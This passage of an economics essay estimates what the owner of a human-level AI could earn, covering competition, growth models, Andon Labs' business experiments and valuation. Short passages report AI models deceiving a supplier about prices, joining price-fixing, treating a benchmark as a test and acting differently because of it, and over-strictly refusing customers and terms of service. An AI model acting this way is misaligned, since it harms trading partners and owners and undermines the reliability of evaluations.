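Auditing might be near the top of this table, since a company needs only one set of audited accounts a year, however cheap audits get. Software might be near the bottom, because many companies want programs they can't afford.

Everyone who sells the work shares the revenue in the table. An owner whose AIs supply 99 of every 100 hours gets 99% of it, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the owner would earn more by selling much less. How much more depends on how readily people leave the profession. If they keep working whatever the pay, the owner's revenue peaks when its AIs have only doubled the supply. The price is then $25, and the owner takes in a quarter of what the whole market used to be worth. If people instead quit as soon as pay drops below $100, the owner can charge $99 and take almost the entire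 market.

### How much more work would clients buy?

Nobody has measured how clients respond to a hundredfold increase in professional work. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, used GPT-5.4 to estimate how demand for work in more than 900 occupations would respond over two to three years to a 10% price cut. Demand for software developers' and graphic designers' work is among the most elastic, on a scale that runs up to 1.8. The estimates are 0.7 for childcare workers and between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers. Richmond calls these rough indicators. The only published estimate the report cites for teachers is 0.72, well above GPT-5.4's estimate.

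At an elasticity of 1.8, a hundredfold increase in supply would raise total revenue nearly eightfold, while at 0.8 it would cut revenue to about a third. But how buyers respond to a 10% price cut is a poor guide to how they would respond to a 90% one. A company might order twice as much software when the price halves and still have no use for a hundred times as much. Richmond also warns that AI could make some work so abundant that even elastic demand wouldn't keep up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) says researchers don't know which jobs will see growing demand.

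The data on demand for AI itself is better. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Several companies often run the same model at different prices, and when one changed its price from one day to the next, its sales responded with an elasticity just above 1. Some customers only switched between companies, so total demand for AI probably responds less in the short run. Over several years it could respond more, as businesses build products that weren't worth building at the old price.

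*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also finds that demand is inelastic overall, but not for some cheap, fast models. As the price of these models fell, people used them for so many more tasks that total use rose sharply.

Business spending on AI has grown quickly even as prices fell. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' annual spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. The models also improved and more businesses learned to use them, so this growth doesn't prove that demand is elastic. Some companies may be nearing the limit of what they will spend. Fortune (2026) reports that the most AI-intensive 1% of firms on Ramp, a platform for managing company expenses, spend about $7,200 per employee per month on AI (about $86,400 a year, as much as many salaries), and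 that this spending is tapering off.

### Competition between sellers

So far, one owner has controlled the supply of AI work. If rivals can run similar AIs, holding back hours mostly gives them the business. In a standard economic model, each of *n* identical sellers chooses how many hours to supply, taking the others' hours as given. The price then settles at

price = c / (1 − 1/(n × e))

where *c* is the cost of supplying one more hour. As an illustration, suppose an hour's worth of work costs $20 in computing, within the $4 to $40 range that today's token prices imply for software work. People will do the same work for $100, so no seller can charge more than that.

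| Number of sellers | Price at elasticity 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $40 |
| 2 | $100 | $40 | $27 |
| 5 | $33 | $25 | $22 |
| 20 | $22 | $21 | $21 |

A lone seller facing inelastic demand would always gain by charging more, so only competition from people keeps its price from rising above $100. With five sellers, the price is much closer to the cost of computing than to a human wage. If sellers compete directly on price and each has enough chips to serve everyone, even two will undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A shortage of chips slows this down, because a seller running at full capacity gains nothing by cutting its price.

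The prices of older AI models have fallen in roughly this way. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. The number of companies running models for customers on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models, which anyone may download and run. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is at least as good and costs 10 cents.

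Prices for the newest models have held up much better. The average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed about the same because customers kept moving to better models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they handled less than 30% of the tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025) similarly found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens at six times the average price of open ones. Customers evidently value something that test scores don't measure, such as reliability or a vendor they trust. The first human-level AI could probably charge for that too, but the leading model on OpenRouter usually stays in the lead for only a few months.

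Even established companies can't always hold their prices. Fortune reports that OpenAI's effective price fell 38% between August 1 and early September 2026, while companies were increasingly choosing cheaper, mid-tier models. Few businesses were switching to the cheapest rivals, since only 3.6% of those on Ramp used open or Chinese models.

Competition also makes businesses that use AI pass savings on to their customers. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels find that US industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labor and materials. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if firms using AI had to compete for customers.

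### When anyone can copy the worker

Hanson's brain emulations take this competition to its limit. Pay for the contract lawyers in his essay on uploads falls even if only a few of them are willing to make copies, since each can make as many as the market will bear. Gizmodo quotes his rule for how far it falls, in which the wage for each type of job is the sum of three costs:

wage = hardware + (training cost / number of trained copies) + the extra pay needed to attract a second competitor

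Suppose hardware costs $2 for each hour of work, training an emulation in some specialty costs $10 million, and each copy works 10,000 hours before its skills are out of date. With 1,000 copies, training adds $1 to the cost of each hour, and the wage is a little over $3. With only 10 copies, training adds $100, and the wage is over $102. Emulations in a rare specialty could therefore still earn wages comparable to a human's, but nearly all of that money would go to paying off the training.

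Hanson also suggests that the copies of one person might agree to limit their numbers and so control the price as a single seller. The agreement would fail if another lawyer of similar ability started making copies. Hanson considers theft a serious danger as well. If someone stole a copy, the agreement would fail because the thief could sell the lawyer's work without having paid for her training.

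Running an emulation faster saves no computing power, but AI Impacts notes that it saves memory, because a fast emulation needs only about as much as a slow one.

These falling wages come with very fast economic growth. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson gives an example where the price of computers halves every two years. While machines are too expensive to replace people, the economy grows 4.3% a year and wages rise with it. Once machines are cheap enough to do human jobs, growth jumps to 45% a year and wages fall as fast as computer prices. In Angle Journal (2015), Hanson explains that extra factories and equipment bring diminishing returns today because the number of workers can't keep up, but factories can produce more emulations as fast as they can build computers.

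This means that each machine's earnings halve every two years. The number of machines at work doubles about every ten months, so an owner who doesn't buy more soon has a tiny share of the market. If an owner bought enough machines to maintain their share, their revenue would grow 45% a year, before subtracting the cost of the new hardware.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a related result without brain emulations. The model assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Computers then take over all the work that growth depends on. People may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality or the arts, but it never pays more than the cost of automating it. For work that people and computers both do,

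wage = A × (computing needed to reproduce an hour of the person's work)

where *A* is the value of what one more unit of computing produces. If half an hour on a chip replaces an hour of someone's work, and an hour on that chip produces $2 of value, the person's hour is worth $1.

But Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. Any group of workers could still produce what it did before AI, so it must be adding at least that much now. For both results to hold, computing has to be expensive. If the average wage stays at $50 an hour and a chip can do an hour of anyone's work in half an hour, an hour on the chip must be worth at least $100, or 50 times the $2 rent in Erdil's calculations. The proof assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce inputs. If AIs and people also compete for land or energy, wages could fall.

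The two models disagree about wages mainly because they treat the supply of computers differently. In Hanson's model, investors build more computers whenever a computer earns more than it costs, which drives down what each one earns. Restrepo's model takes the growth of computing as given, and an extra unit keeps its value because output grows along with computing. Almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing in Restrepo's model, while other kinds of capital, such as factories, still receive at least half in Hanson's example. The company that developed the AI may not receive the income from computing if it rents its chips.

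Restrepo also considers how sudden the change would be. If chips are already plentiful when AI becomes able to do the last part of a job, pay for that job drops at once to the cost of the computing needed to do it. If chips are scarce, AI takes over the job gradually, starting with the parts that need the least computing, and pay never falls abruptly. The owner of the first human-level AI would earn far more in the second case, because each hour of the AI's work would sell for close to a human wage until there were enough chips to replace most of the people doing the job.

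### Would AI labor stay expensive?

Steven Byrnes (2025) shows in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* that two well-tested economic principles lead to opposite predictions about the price of AI labor. The first is that labor keeps its value as the human population grows, because people find new and productive things to do. An AI that can do whatever an ambitious adult can do should also keep finding valuable work, so the price of its labor should stay high. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product rises, manufacturers build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply. AI labor is also a manufactured product, made from chips and electricity, so its price should fall.

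Both principles could hold for a while if demand and supply grew quickly together. When the price is high, manufacturers rush to build more AIs, and when it's low, the AIs rush to find new uses for themselves. Byrnes argues that this would make the world economy grow by far more than 100% a year, which contradicts a third principle, that economies don't grow that fast. An economist therefore has to give up at least one of the three. Byrnes would give up the third, assuming people stay in control of the AIs.

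The price of AI work rises if demand grows faster than supply and falls if supply grows faster. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1, the supply of AI work triples every year, and the amount clients would buy at any given price doubles. The price then falls by a third each year, while total revenue doubles. If demand instead triples and supply doubles, the price rises by half each year.

Commenters on the essay objected that "high" and "low" mean little without a unit, because AI labor could get cheaper in dollars and still earn several times what it costs to run. They also pointed out that results could differ by market, so AI work might become nearly free in translation while staying expensive in litigation. Byrnes replied that anyone who predicts a high price still has to explain why new jobs would appear faster than new chips. He guesses that the computing for a human-level AI would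 cost well under 10 cents an hour.

Byrnes's AI can also operate robots and start companies. An AI that does only remote work would have more difficulty creating demand for its own labor, since many new businesses need people or machines on site.

### If AI did all remote work

Matthew Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI, which classed 34% of job tasks as remote, also estimates how much the economy would grow if AI could do them. It uses a production function, an equation that relates an economy's output to what goes into it:

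Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of other work, *A* is the level of technology, and α is the share of remote tasks, 0.34. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution between remote work and other work, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Barnett illustrates the difference with two industries. Machines made farming far more productive, but people can eat only so much, and agriculture shrank to between 1% and 2% of US output. Mechanized spinning and weaving had the opposite effect in Britain, where textiles grew into a key part of the economy. Remote work's share of the economy would shrink as farming's did if σ is below 1, and grow as textiles' did if σ is above 1.

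Barnett multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that half the people AI displaces move to other jobs. If σ is 0.5, output roughly doubles. If none of the displaced people moved, even unlimited remote work would raise output to only about 1.5 times its current level, because too few people would be available for all the other work. If σ is 10, output grows more than tenfold, which Epoch AI presents as the more likely case.

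The main evidence for a high σ comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9%, and much of that drop may have come from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett concludes that remote work replaced in-person work quite easily. Fitting the equation to US data gave a σ of 12.9, though he says to take this number with "a huge grain of salt".

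The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high number. The jobs that moved online were the ones that could move most easily, so we can infer little from them about surgery or bricklaying. Government stimulus also supported output during those months. Barnett himself notes that official figures may not reflect a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. And most people who went home kept doing the same jobs, which is very different from adding hundreds of times as many workers.

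Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. Most fell between 1 and 3, but journals tend to publish lower estimates, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 4. This review is a more cautious guide, though many skilled jobs, such as nursing, aren't done remotely.

The lower bound of 0.5 is also doubtful. Barnett borrowed it from studies of how easily people replace food with other goods, where researchers often choose the number instead of measuring it. Research on how industries combine their inputs has found values much closer to zero. If σ were 0.25, output would rise by only about 44% under the same equation, even with half the displaced people in new jobs.

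Another problem is that the equation keeps σ constant while remote work grows a thousandfold. Companies can easily use a little more accounting and a little less bricklaying. But once accounting is almost free, nearly all the cost of a building is for work that AI can't do, and more accounting adds almost nothing. In a two-industry version of the model, output can level off at about 2.3 times today's even if σ starts at about 10 and the remote share at 34%, as in Barnett's. Barnett's equation also leaves out new inventions, which could raise growth.

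### One owner's income in a larger economy

Growth in total output doesn't tell us what an AI's owner would earn. The same equation gives the market price of an hour of remote work, which changes in proportion to (Y/R)^(1/σ). As an illustration, suppose an hour sells for $100 today and the amount of remote work rises a thousandfold. The last column gives the revenue of one AI that works at human speed and sells every hour of the year, before any costs:

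| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Price of an hour | Yearly revenue of one AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 0.04 cents | $3 |
| 2 | 130 times | $36 | $318,000 |
| 4 | 240 times | $70 | $614,000 |
| 10 | 300 times | $89 | $777,000 |

In the top row, the economy nearly doubles and each AI earns about $3 a year. In practice, owners would stop adding AIs long before that, since nobody would run one for less than the cost of its electricity. If an hour of AI work costs $4 to supply, the price falls to $4 when there is about nine times as much remote work as today. By then output is 1.8 times its original level, so almost all the growth has happened, but the owners only cover their costs.

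In the bottom row, the price never falls below about $89, however many AIs there are, because remote work can replace nearly everything else. An owner whose AI costs $4 an hour would make at least $85 an hour from it. Anyone else who built one would too, so the race Byrnes describes would never end.

The equation can produce that result because it leaves out factories, energy and land. Another analysis by Barnett for Epoch AI adds physical capital such as buildings and machines. The wage is then proportional to L^(a−1) × K^b, where *L* is the number of workers, including AIs, *K* is the amount of capital, and *a* and *b* are between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in workers with the same buildings and machines would cut a $100 wage to about $16. If capital also grew a hundredfold and *b* were 0.4, the wage would stay at $100. Barnett expects computing to grow much faster than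 things like railroads at first, though he thinks new technology could offset this for many years. In the long run, he expects land and energy to run short and wages to fall toward the cost of the energy an AI uses.

Whoever owns the scarcest input would collect most of the difference between the price of AI work and its cost. A company with the only human-level AI could collect that difference by limiting how many hours of work it sold. Once several companies had such an AI, the money would go to the owners of chips, power plants or land, whichever was scarcest, and an AI company that rented its chips would earn little more than an ordinary business.

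## Could it earn more by founding companies?

If competition pushes the price of AI work down toward the cost of computing, an owner could stop selling the AI's hours and use them to start businesses. A consultant gets paid whether or not the work leads to a profit, but a founder pays the costs up front and keeps any profit, so the same work can earn a founder far more or lose money. The founder also has to find capital, sign contracts with suppliers and win customers, most of which a consultant can leave to the client.

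Suppose an AI writes a program that would take a person 1,000 hours, and the computing costs $20 for each of those hours. If a client pays $100 an hour for the work, the AI's owner makes $80,000. If the owner instead starts a company to sell the program and spends another $50,000 on advertising, a success might bring in $400,000, for a profit of $330,000, while a failure would lose $70,000. On average, founding the company earns more only if its chance of success is above 37.5%. If competition had cut the price of client work to $25 an hour, a 19% chance would be enough.

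### What do founders earn?

The economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward (2010) studied founders backed by venture capital in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*. Founders received an average of $5.8 million when their companies went public or were acquired, including those whose companies failed. But almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward calculated that, for a moderately cautious person, founding such a company was worth hardly more than an ordinary salaried job.

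The owner of a fast AI could spread the risk over many companies, so the average matters more to that owner than to a human founder. Suppose each company takes seven years and 2,500 hours of the founder's work a year. The $5.8 million then comes to about $330 an hour. An AI at 100 times human speed could do the founder's work for 350 companies at once and earn about $290 million a year, over three times the $87.6 million it would earn by selling its time at $100 an hour.

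That estimate is almost certainly too high. Venture capitalists had already turned down most of the people who asked them for money, and the founders they chose often had contacts and a track record that a new AI would lack. Venture capitalists would also have to invest $3.5 billion in 350 companies with the same untested founder, at $10 million each.

The average also depends heavily on a few huge successes. If one founder in 1,000 receives $1 billion, that alone adds $1 million to the average. Yet an owner with 350 companies would have only about a 30% chance of at least one such success, so most owners would earn less than the average.

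A famous founder is an even worse guide, because we identify great founders only after their companies succeed. Others may have had similar skills and ideas but worse timing. A human-level AI is also only about as good as a skilled professional, and most skilled professionals couldn't build a billion-dollar company no matter how much time they had.

### Copying a whole company

A fast AI could change a product overnight in response to complaints, but it would still have to wait for customers to try the new version. Being able to copy itself may help an AI founder more than speed does. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people think too much about how clever each AI will be and too little about what AIs could do as a group.

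Companies today struggle to hire and train good people. An AI company could copy a team that had worked well together, with all its skills, and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. It could afford to train the team very deeply because the cost would be spread across all the copies, as it is for Hanson's emulations. But the market may not have room for a thousand dental billing companies, so the owner would save most on training in skills that are useful in many kinds of business.

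Patel also expects copying to change management. A human chief executive can't read every contract or answer every customer, but copies of an AI chief executive could. A successful company could then copy itself, which human companies do badly because each new branch has different people in it. Patel is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right.

In a related argument, the cryptographer Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) proposes that companies staffed by AIs could benefit from growing much larger than companies staffed by people. Big companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, but their employees have their own aims. Managers protect their departments, people hide mistakes, and the company pays others to check on them. These costs grow faster than the number of employees, so at some size a company stops gaining from growth. If every worker were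 an AI trying to do what the chief executive wanted, most of these costs would disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

The argument depends on AIs reliably doing what the person in charge wants. Even if they do, the conflict between managers and shareholders could get worse. Patel points out that AI managers would know everything about the company while its outside shareholders knew almost nothing, so the shareholders would find it hard to tell whether the managers were serving them.

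Patel doesn't expect a single company to take over the economy. A company can plan its own work efficiently and still be wrong about what people want to buy, and it finds out through profits and losses. A very large company with few competitors would get less of that feedback.

Dai's argument is also better evidence about costs than about profits. A sole owner of such an AI can keep the savings, but if several owners have one, all their companies can grow, and competition passes much of the savings on to customers.

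### The same ideas and the same mistakes

A flaw shared by every copy is as much of a problem for an owner with many companies as for one with many outcome-based contracts. The copies might all underestimate how long hospitals take to pay, for example. If the results of any two companies have a correlation of ρ, then *n* companies spread the risk only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 350 companies and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about 10. Adding more companies would hardly help, since the figure can never go above 1/ρ. An owner could lower the correlation by using different models or choosing unrelated industries, but would then save less on training.

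Copies of the AI are also likely to notice the same opportunities. If one copy can find an unmet demand and meet it in a day, so can every other copy, including those that rivals rent. They would all bid for the same advertising space and undercut one another's prices. Patel expects companies to depend more on data and designs that competitors can't copy, because skilled labor would no longer give them an advantage.

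Customers limit the number of openings too. A business that signs a yearly software contract thinks about switching once a year, however often a rival improves its product.

### Running a simulated vending machine

The San Francisco startup Andon Labs has done much of the testing of AI as a business manager, starting with a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench*, its co-founder Petersson (2025) reports that the best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered.

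The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, bargain by email, set prices and deal with refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average final balance of $15,515.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, or four times as much. A human-level AI should come closer to that figure, although Andon Labs calculated it rather than getting it from people playing the game.

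These profits are many times the cost of computing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol finished with $14,428. Subtracting the initial $500 leaves a profit of about $19 for each dollar of computing for Astra and about $134 for Sol. By comparison, an owner who sold software work at $100 an hour would take in $2.50 to $25 for each dollar of computing.

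But the simulation makes business easier in some ways. The AI restocks the machine with a software command, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to carry boxes. One machine has a limited number of customers, so an AI that thinks ten times faster won't sell ten times as many drinks.

Competition reduced the profits. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 finished with an average balance of about $8,850 when they ran machines at the same location, compared with $11,400 when each had a location to itself. That is a 22% drop with only three sellers, though it comes from just four games.

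Some models also recognize that the business isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled descriptions of the test and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low rank may be due as much to its suspicion of the test as to poor business sense.

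### Real shops

AI has done worse with real shops. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the AI could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but it lost money in the roughly month-long first phase. It made mistakes, and customers talked it into discounts.

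It did better in the second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, new instructions, and more tools and AI roles all at once, so we can't tell which helped.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had AIs running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the AIs made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in to help. A later machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded its AI to give away all the stock.

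In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an AI that runs on Claude. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who went there five months later. The shop sold board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and the reporter was the only customer on a sunny afternoon. Luna had $60,000 left of the $100,000 it started with, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens.

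Luna's memory was also a problem. Before it fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, someone had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with an AI manager called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. About a month later, the café had taken in $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the early loss is weak evidence about whether the café can make a profit.

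Mona had arranged the electricity, hired baristas and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and sometimes forgot to order bread in time. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) writes that an Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited memory, because it lost track of what it had already ordered.

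The results in November are harder to blame on setup costs. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café's revenue, not counting wages, rent or coffee.

These shops are among the closest things to companies run mainly by AI, and even they depend heavily on people. One of Andon Market's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. A café is also an odd choice for an AI that works through a computer, because most of the work is physical and managing faster doesn't bring in more customers.

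### Fifteen startups in 77 hours

Andon Labs' newest experiment is a better test because the AIs chose their own business ideas and sold online. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses on November 30, 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments. *Make Me a Million-Bench* (Andon Labs) lists the results, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules.

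The AIs couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. They also had to offer something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses don't include the cost of computing. Astra came first mainly because it did so little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly.

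Fable found paying customers. It took in $316 from reports that builders need for energy permits and $338 from same-day funeral programs. But the funeral business lost $503, the most of all 15 businesses.

All 12 sales came through Google ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that 4% with the same ads and prices, its revenue would have been about $1,640. Assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill, it would still have lost about $70 in total, rather than $1,013, before paying for its computing.

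Three days is too short to judge most businesses, and many human founders would also have lost money by then. A longer trial would give the AIs time to drop bad ideas and win repeat customers, though it might also reveal refunds and complaints that hadn't yet arrived. Still, the AIs could set up 15 companies within days but had trouble keeping the cost of finding a customer below what the customer would spend, which suggests that finding customers is the harder part.

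Several of the 15 businesses also seem to have been after the same Christmas shoppers, judging by names such as Santa Picked Up and Jolly Take. If there were thousands of AI founders, the ads would probably cost more and each business would get fewer clicks.

### Who would own the money?

An AI can run a company, but under US law it can't own one. The law doesn't treat an AI as a legal person, so a person or company has to hold the shares, have the bank account and be the party to any contract. At Andon Labs' shops, for example, the staff formally work for Andon Labs, not for the AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

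An AI can still agree to a contract on someone else's behalf. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person has read it. But an AI may hesitate to use this power. In the 77-hour experiment, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses and asked for human help 21 times.

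The owner is also responsible for what the AI does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

This liability could be expensive, judging by how some models behave in the vending simulation. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old supplier charged the reduced prices. The earlier Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing agreement in all six of its games against other AIs. Price-fixing between real competitors is a crime in the United States. An owner with hundreds of companies could face hundreds of lawsuits over the same behavior.

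The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way around the ban on ownership. Someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that the company must follow the AI's decisions, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Even if courts did, the company would own the money, and the AI would only control how the company spent it.

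The business may also belong to someone other than the AI's developer. If a real vending machine earned what Astra earned in the simulation, OpenAI would receive about $810 in fees for the year, and the machine's owner would keep the remaining $14,200 or so. To get any of that profit, OpenAI would have to start the business itself or take a share in it.

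## What is the present value of its earnings?

The owner of an AI, or of a business that runs on one, receives its profits for as long as they last. An AI that works around the clock at 10 times human speed, and sells each human hour's worth of work for $100, would bring in $8.76 million a year before computing costs. If that income never changed, a buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would pay $87.6 million for it. If the income halved every year, the same buyer would pay $14.6 million.

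As an illustration, the earlier formula E₁/(r + d) gives these values for other combinations of the discount rate *r* and the yearly fall in income *d*:

| Yearly fall in income | At a 5% discount rate | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $175 million | $87.6 million | $58.4 million |
| 20% | $35.0 million | $29.2 million | $25.0 million |
| 50% | $15.9 million | $14.6 million | $13.5 million |
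| 90% | $9.2 million | $8.8 million | $8.3 million |

The discount rate matters a great deal if the income lasts. Raising it from 5% to 15% removes two-thirds of the value of a permanent income, but only about 15% of the value of an income that halves every year. If an AI's price is falling quickly, the speed of that fall matters more to a buyer than the discount rate.

The bottom row is closest to what has happened with older models, since the price of matching their performance has fallen by more than 90% a year. An AI whose income fell that fast would be worth about one year's income.

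The first human-level AI could do better for a while, because it would compete mainly with people until a rival AI appeared. Suppose it earns the full $8.76 million a year for two years, and its income then falls 90% a year. At a 10% discount rate, it would be worth $15.9 million, most of it from those first two years. A third year without a rival would raise its value to $22.4 million.

The risk of a sudden end to the income has the same effect on value as a gradual decline. If there is a 50% chance each year that a better AI will take all the customers, the expected income halves every year, and the AI is again worth $14.6 million. But a cautious buyer of a single AI would pay less, because its income could end at any time.

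Computing costs reduce all these values. At $20 for each hour of work, the AI makes a profit of $80 an hour in its first year. If the price of its work halves every year while the computing cost stays at $20, the profit is $30 an hour in the second year and $5 in the third, after which the owner would do better to switch the AI off. Those three years of profit are worth $8.9 million today. If the computing cost also halves every year, the AI is worth $11.7 million.

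### A tenfold increase in world output

Some estimates of what human-level AI is worth are hundreds of millions of times larger, because they count its value to the whole world. The best known is in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He considers AI that can quickly learn to do well at anything people do well, including physical work using robots. He estimates the value of giving everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States.

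That would raise world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Russell puts the present value of the increase at $13.5 quadrillion, or 13,500 trillion dollars, at a discount rate of 5%. The calculation is the same as for an AI with a permanent income:

(750 − 76) / 0.05 = 13,480 trillion dollars

The estimate has spread widely. According to his *AI Regulation*, Russell told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that the cash value was at least $14 quadrillion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the original figure as an illustration of how AI could raise living standards. The sum is the value of extra goods and services spread over everyone on Earth and all future years, so nobody would receive it in cash.

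The answer depends heavily on the 5% discount rate, since at 10% the present value would be $6.7 quadrillion. Russell also allows for a gradual change, which gives $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. Even over twenty years, the world economy would have to grow 12% a year to reach $750 trillion, and over ten years it would have to grow 26% a year. Russell notes that the last tenfold increase in world GDP per person took 190 years.

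The simple version also compares the $750 trillion with an economy that never grows. Without AI, steady growth of 2% a year would bring the world to the same level after about 116 years. If we count only the gap until then, the gain from AI is worth about $12.5 quadrillion. This correction is small because money that far in the future is worth very little today.

Costs could matter more, because GDP includes what the world spends on building and replacing factories, robots and data centers, which people can't consume. If a quarter of the extra output went to that, the rest would be worth $10.1 quadrillion.

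The estimate is even less useful for working out anyone's income, because falling prices can pass most of the gain to customers. Russell mentions that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that land and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. But the calculation adds everyone's gains together, so the present value would be the same whether a few landowners took most of the increase or everyone shared it equally.

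Russell's AI can also do physical work, such as cooking dinner for a hundred guests and building bridges. An AI limited to remote work would add much less to output. In the low case of Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI, automating all remote work roughly doubles output. If world output doubled from $76 trillion, Russell's method would give a present value of $1.5 quadrillion, about a ninth of his original figure.

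### How far apart are the growth forecasts?

Most economists expect far less than a tenfold increase. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% larger than it would have been without AI at the low end, and more than ten times as large at the high end.

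In one of the low forecasts, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years. At the other extreme, scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek reach GDP growth of 18% a year. Ten years at that rate would make the economy more than five times as large, a gain several hundred times the one Acemoglu expects. AI Frontiers calls the difference 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with a single year of Korinek's growth.

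A forecast by the bank Goldman Sachs falls between these estimates. The bank predicted that widespread use of AI could, over ten years, raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts this to an extra 0.68% of growth a year. By Russell's method, a permanent gain of $7 trillion a year is worth $140 trillion, about a hundredth of his figure.

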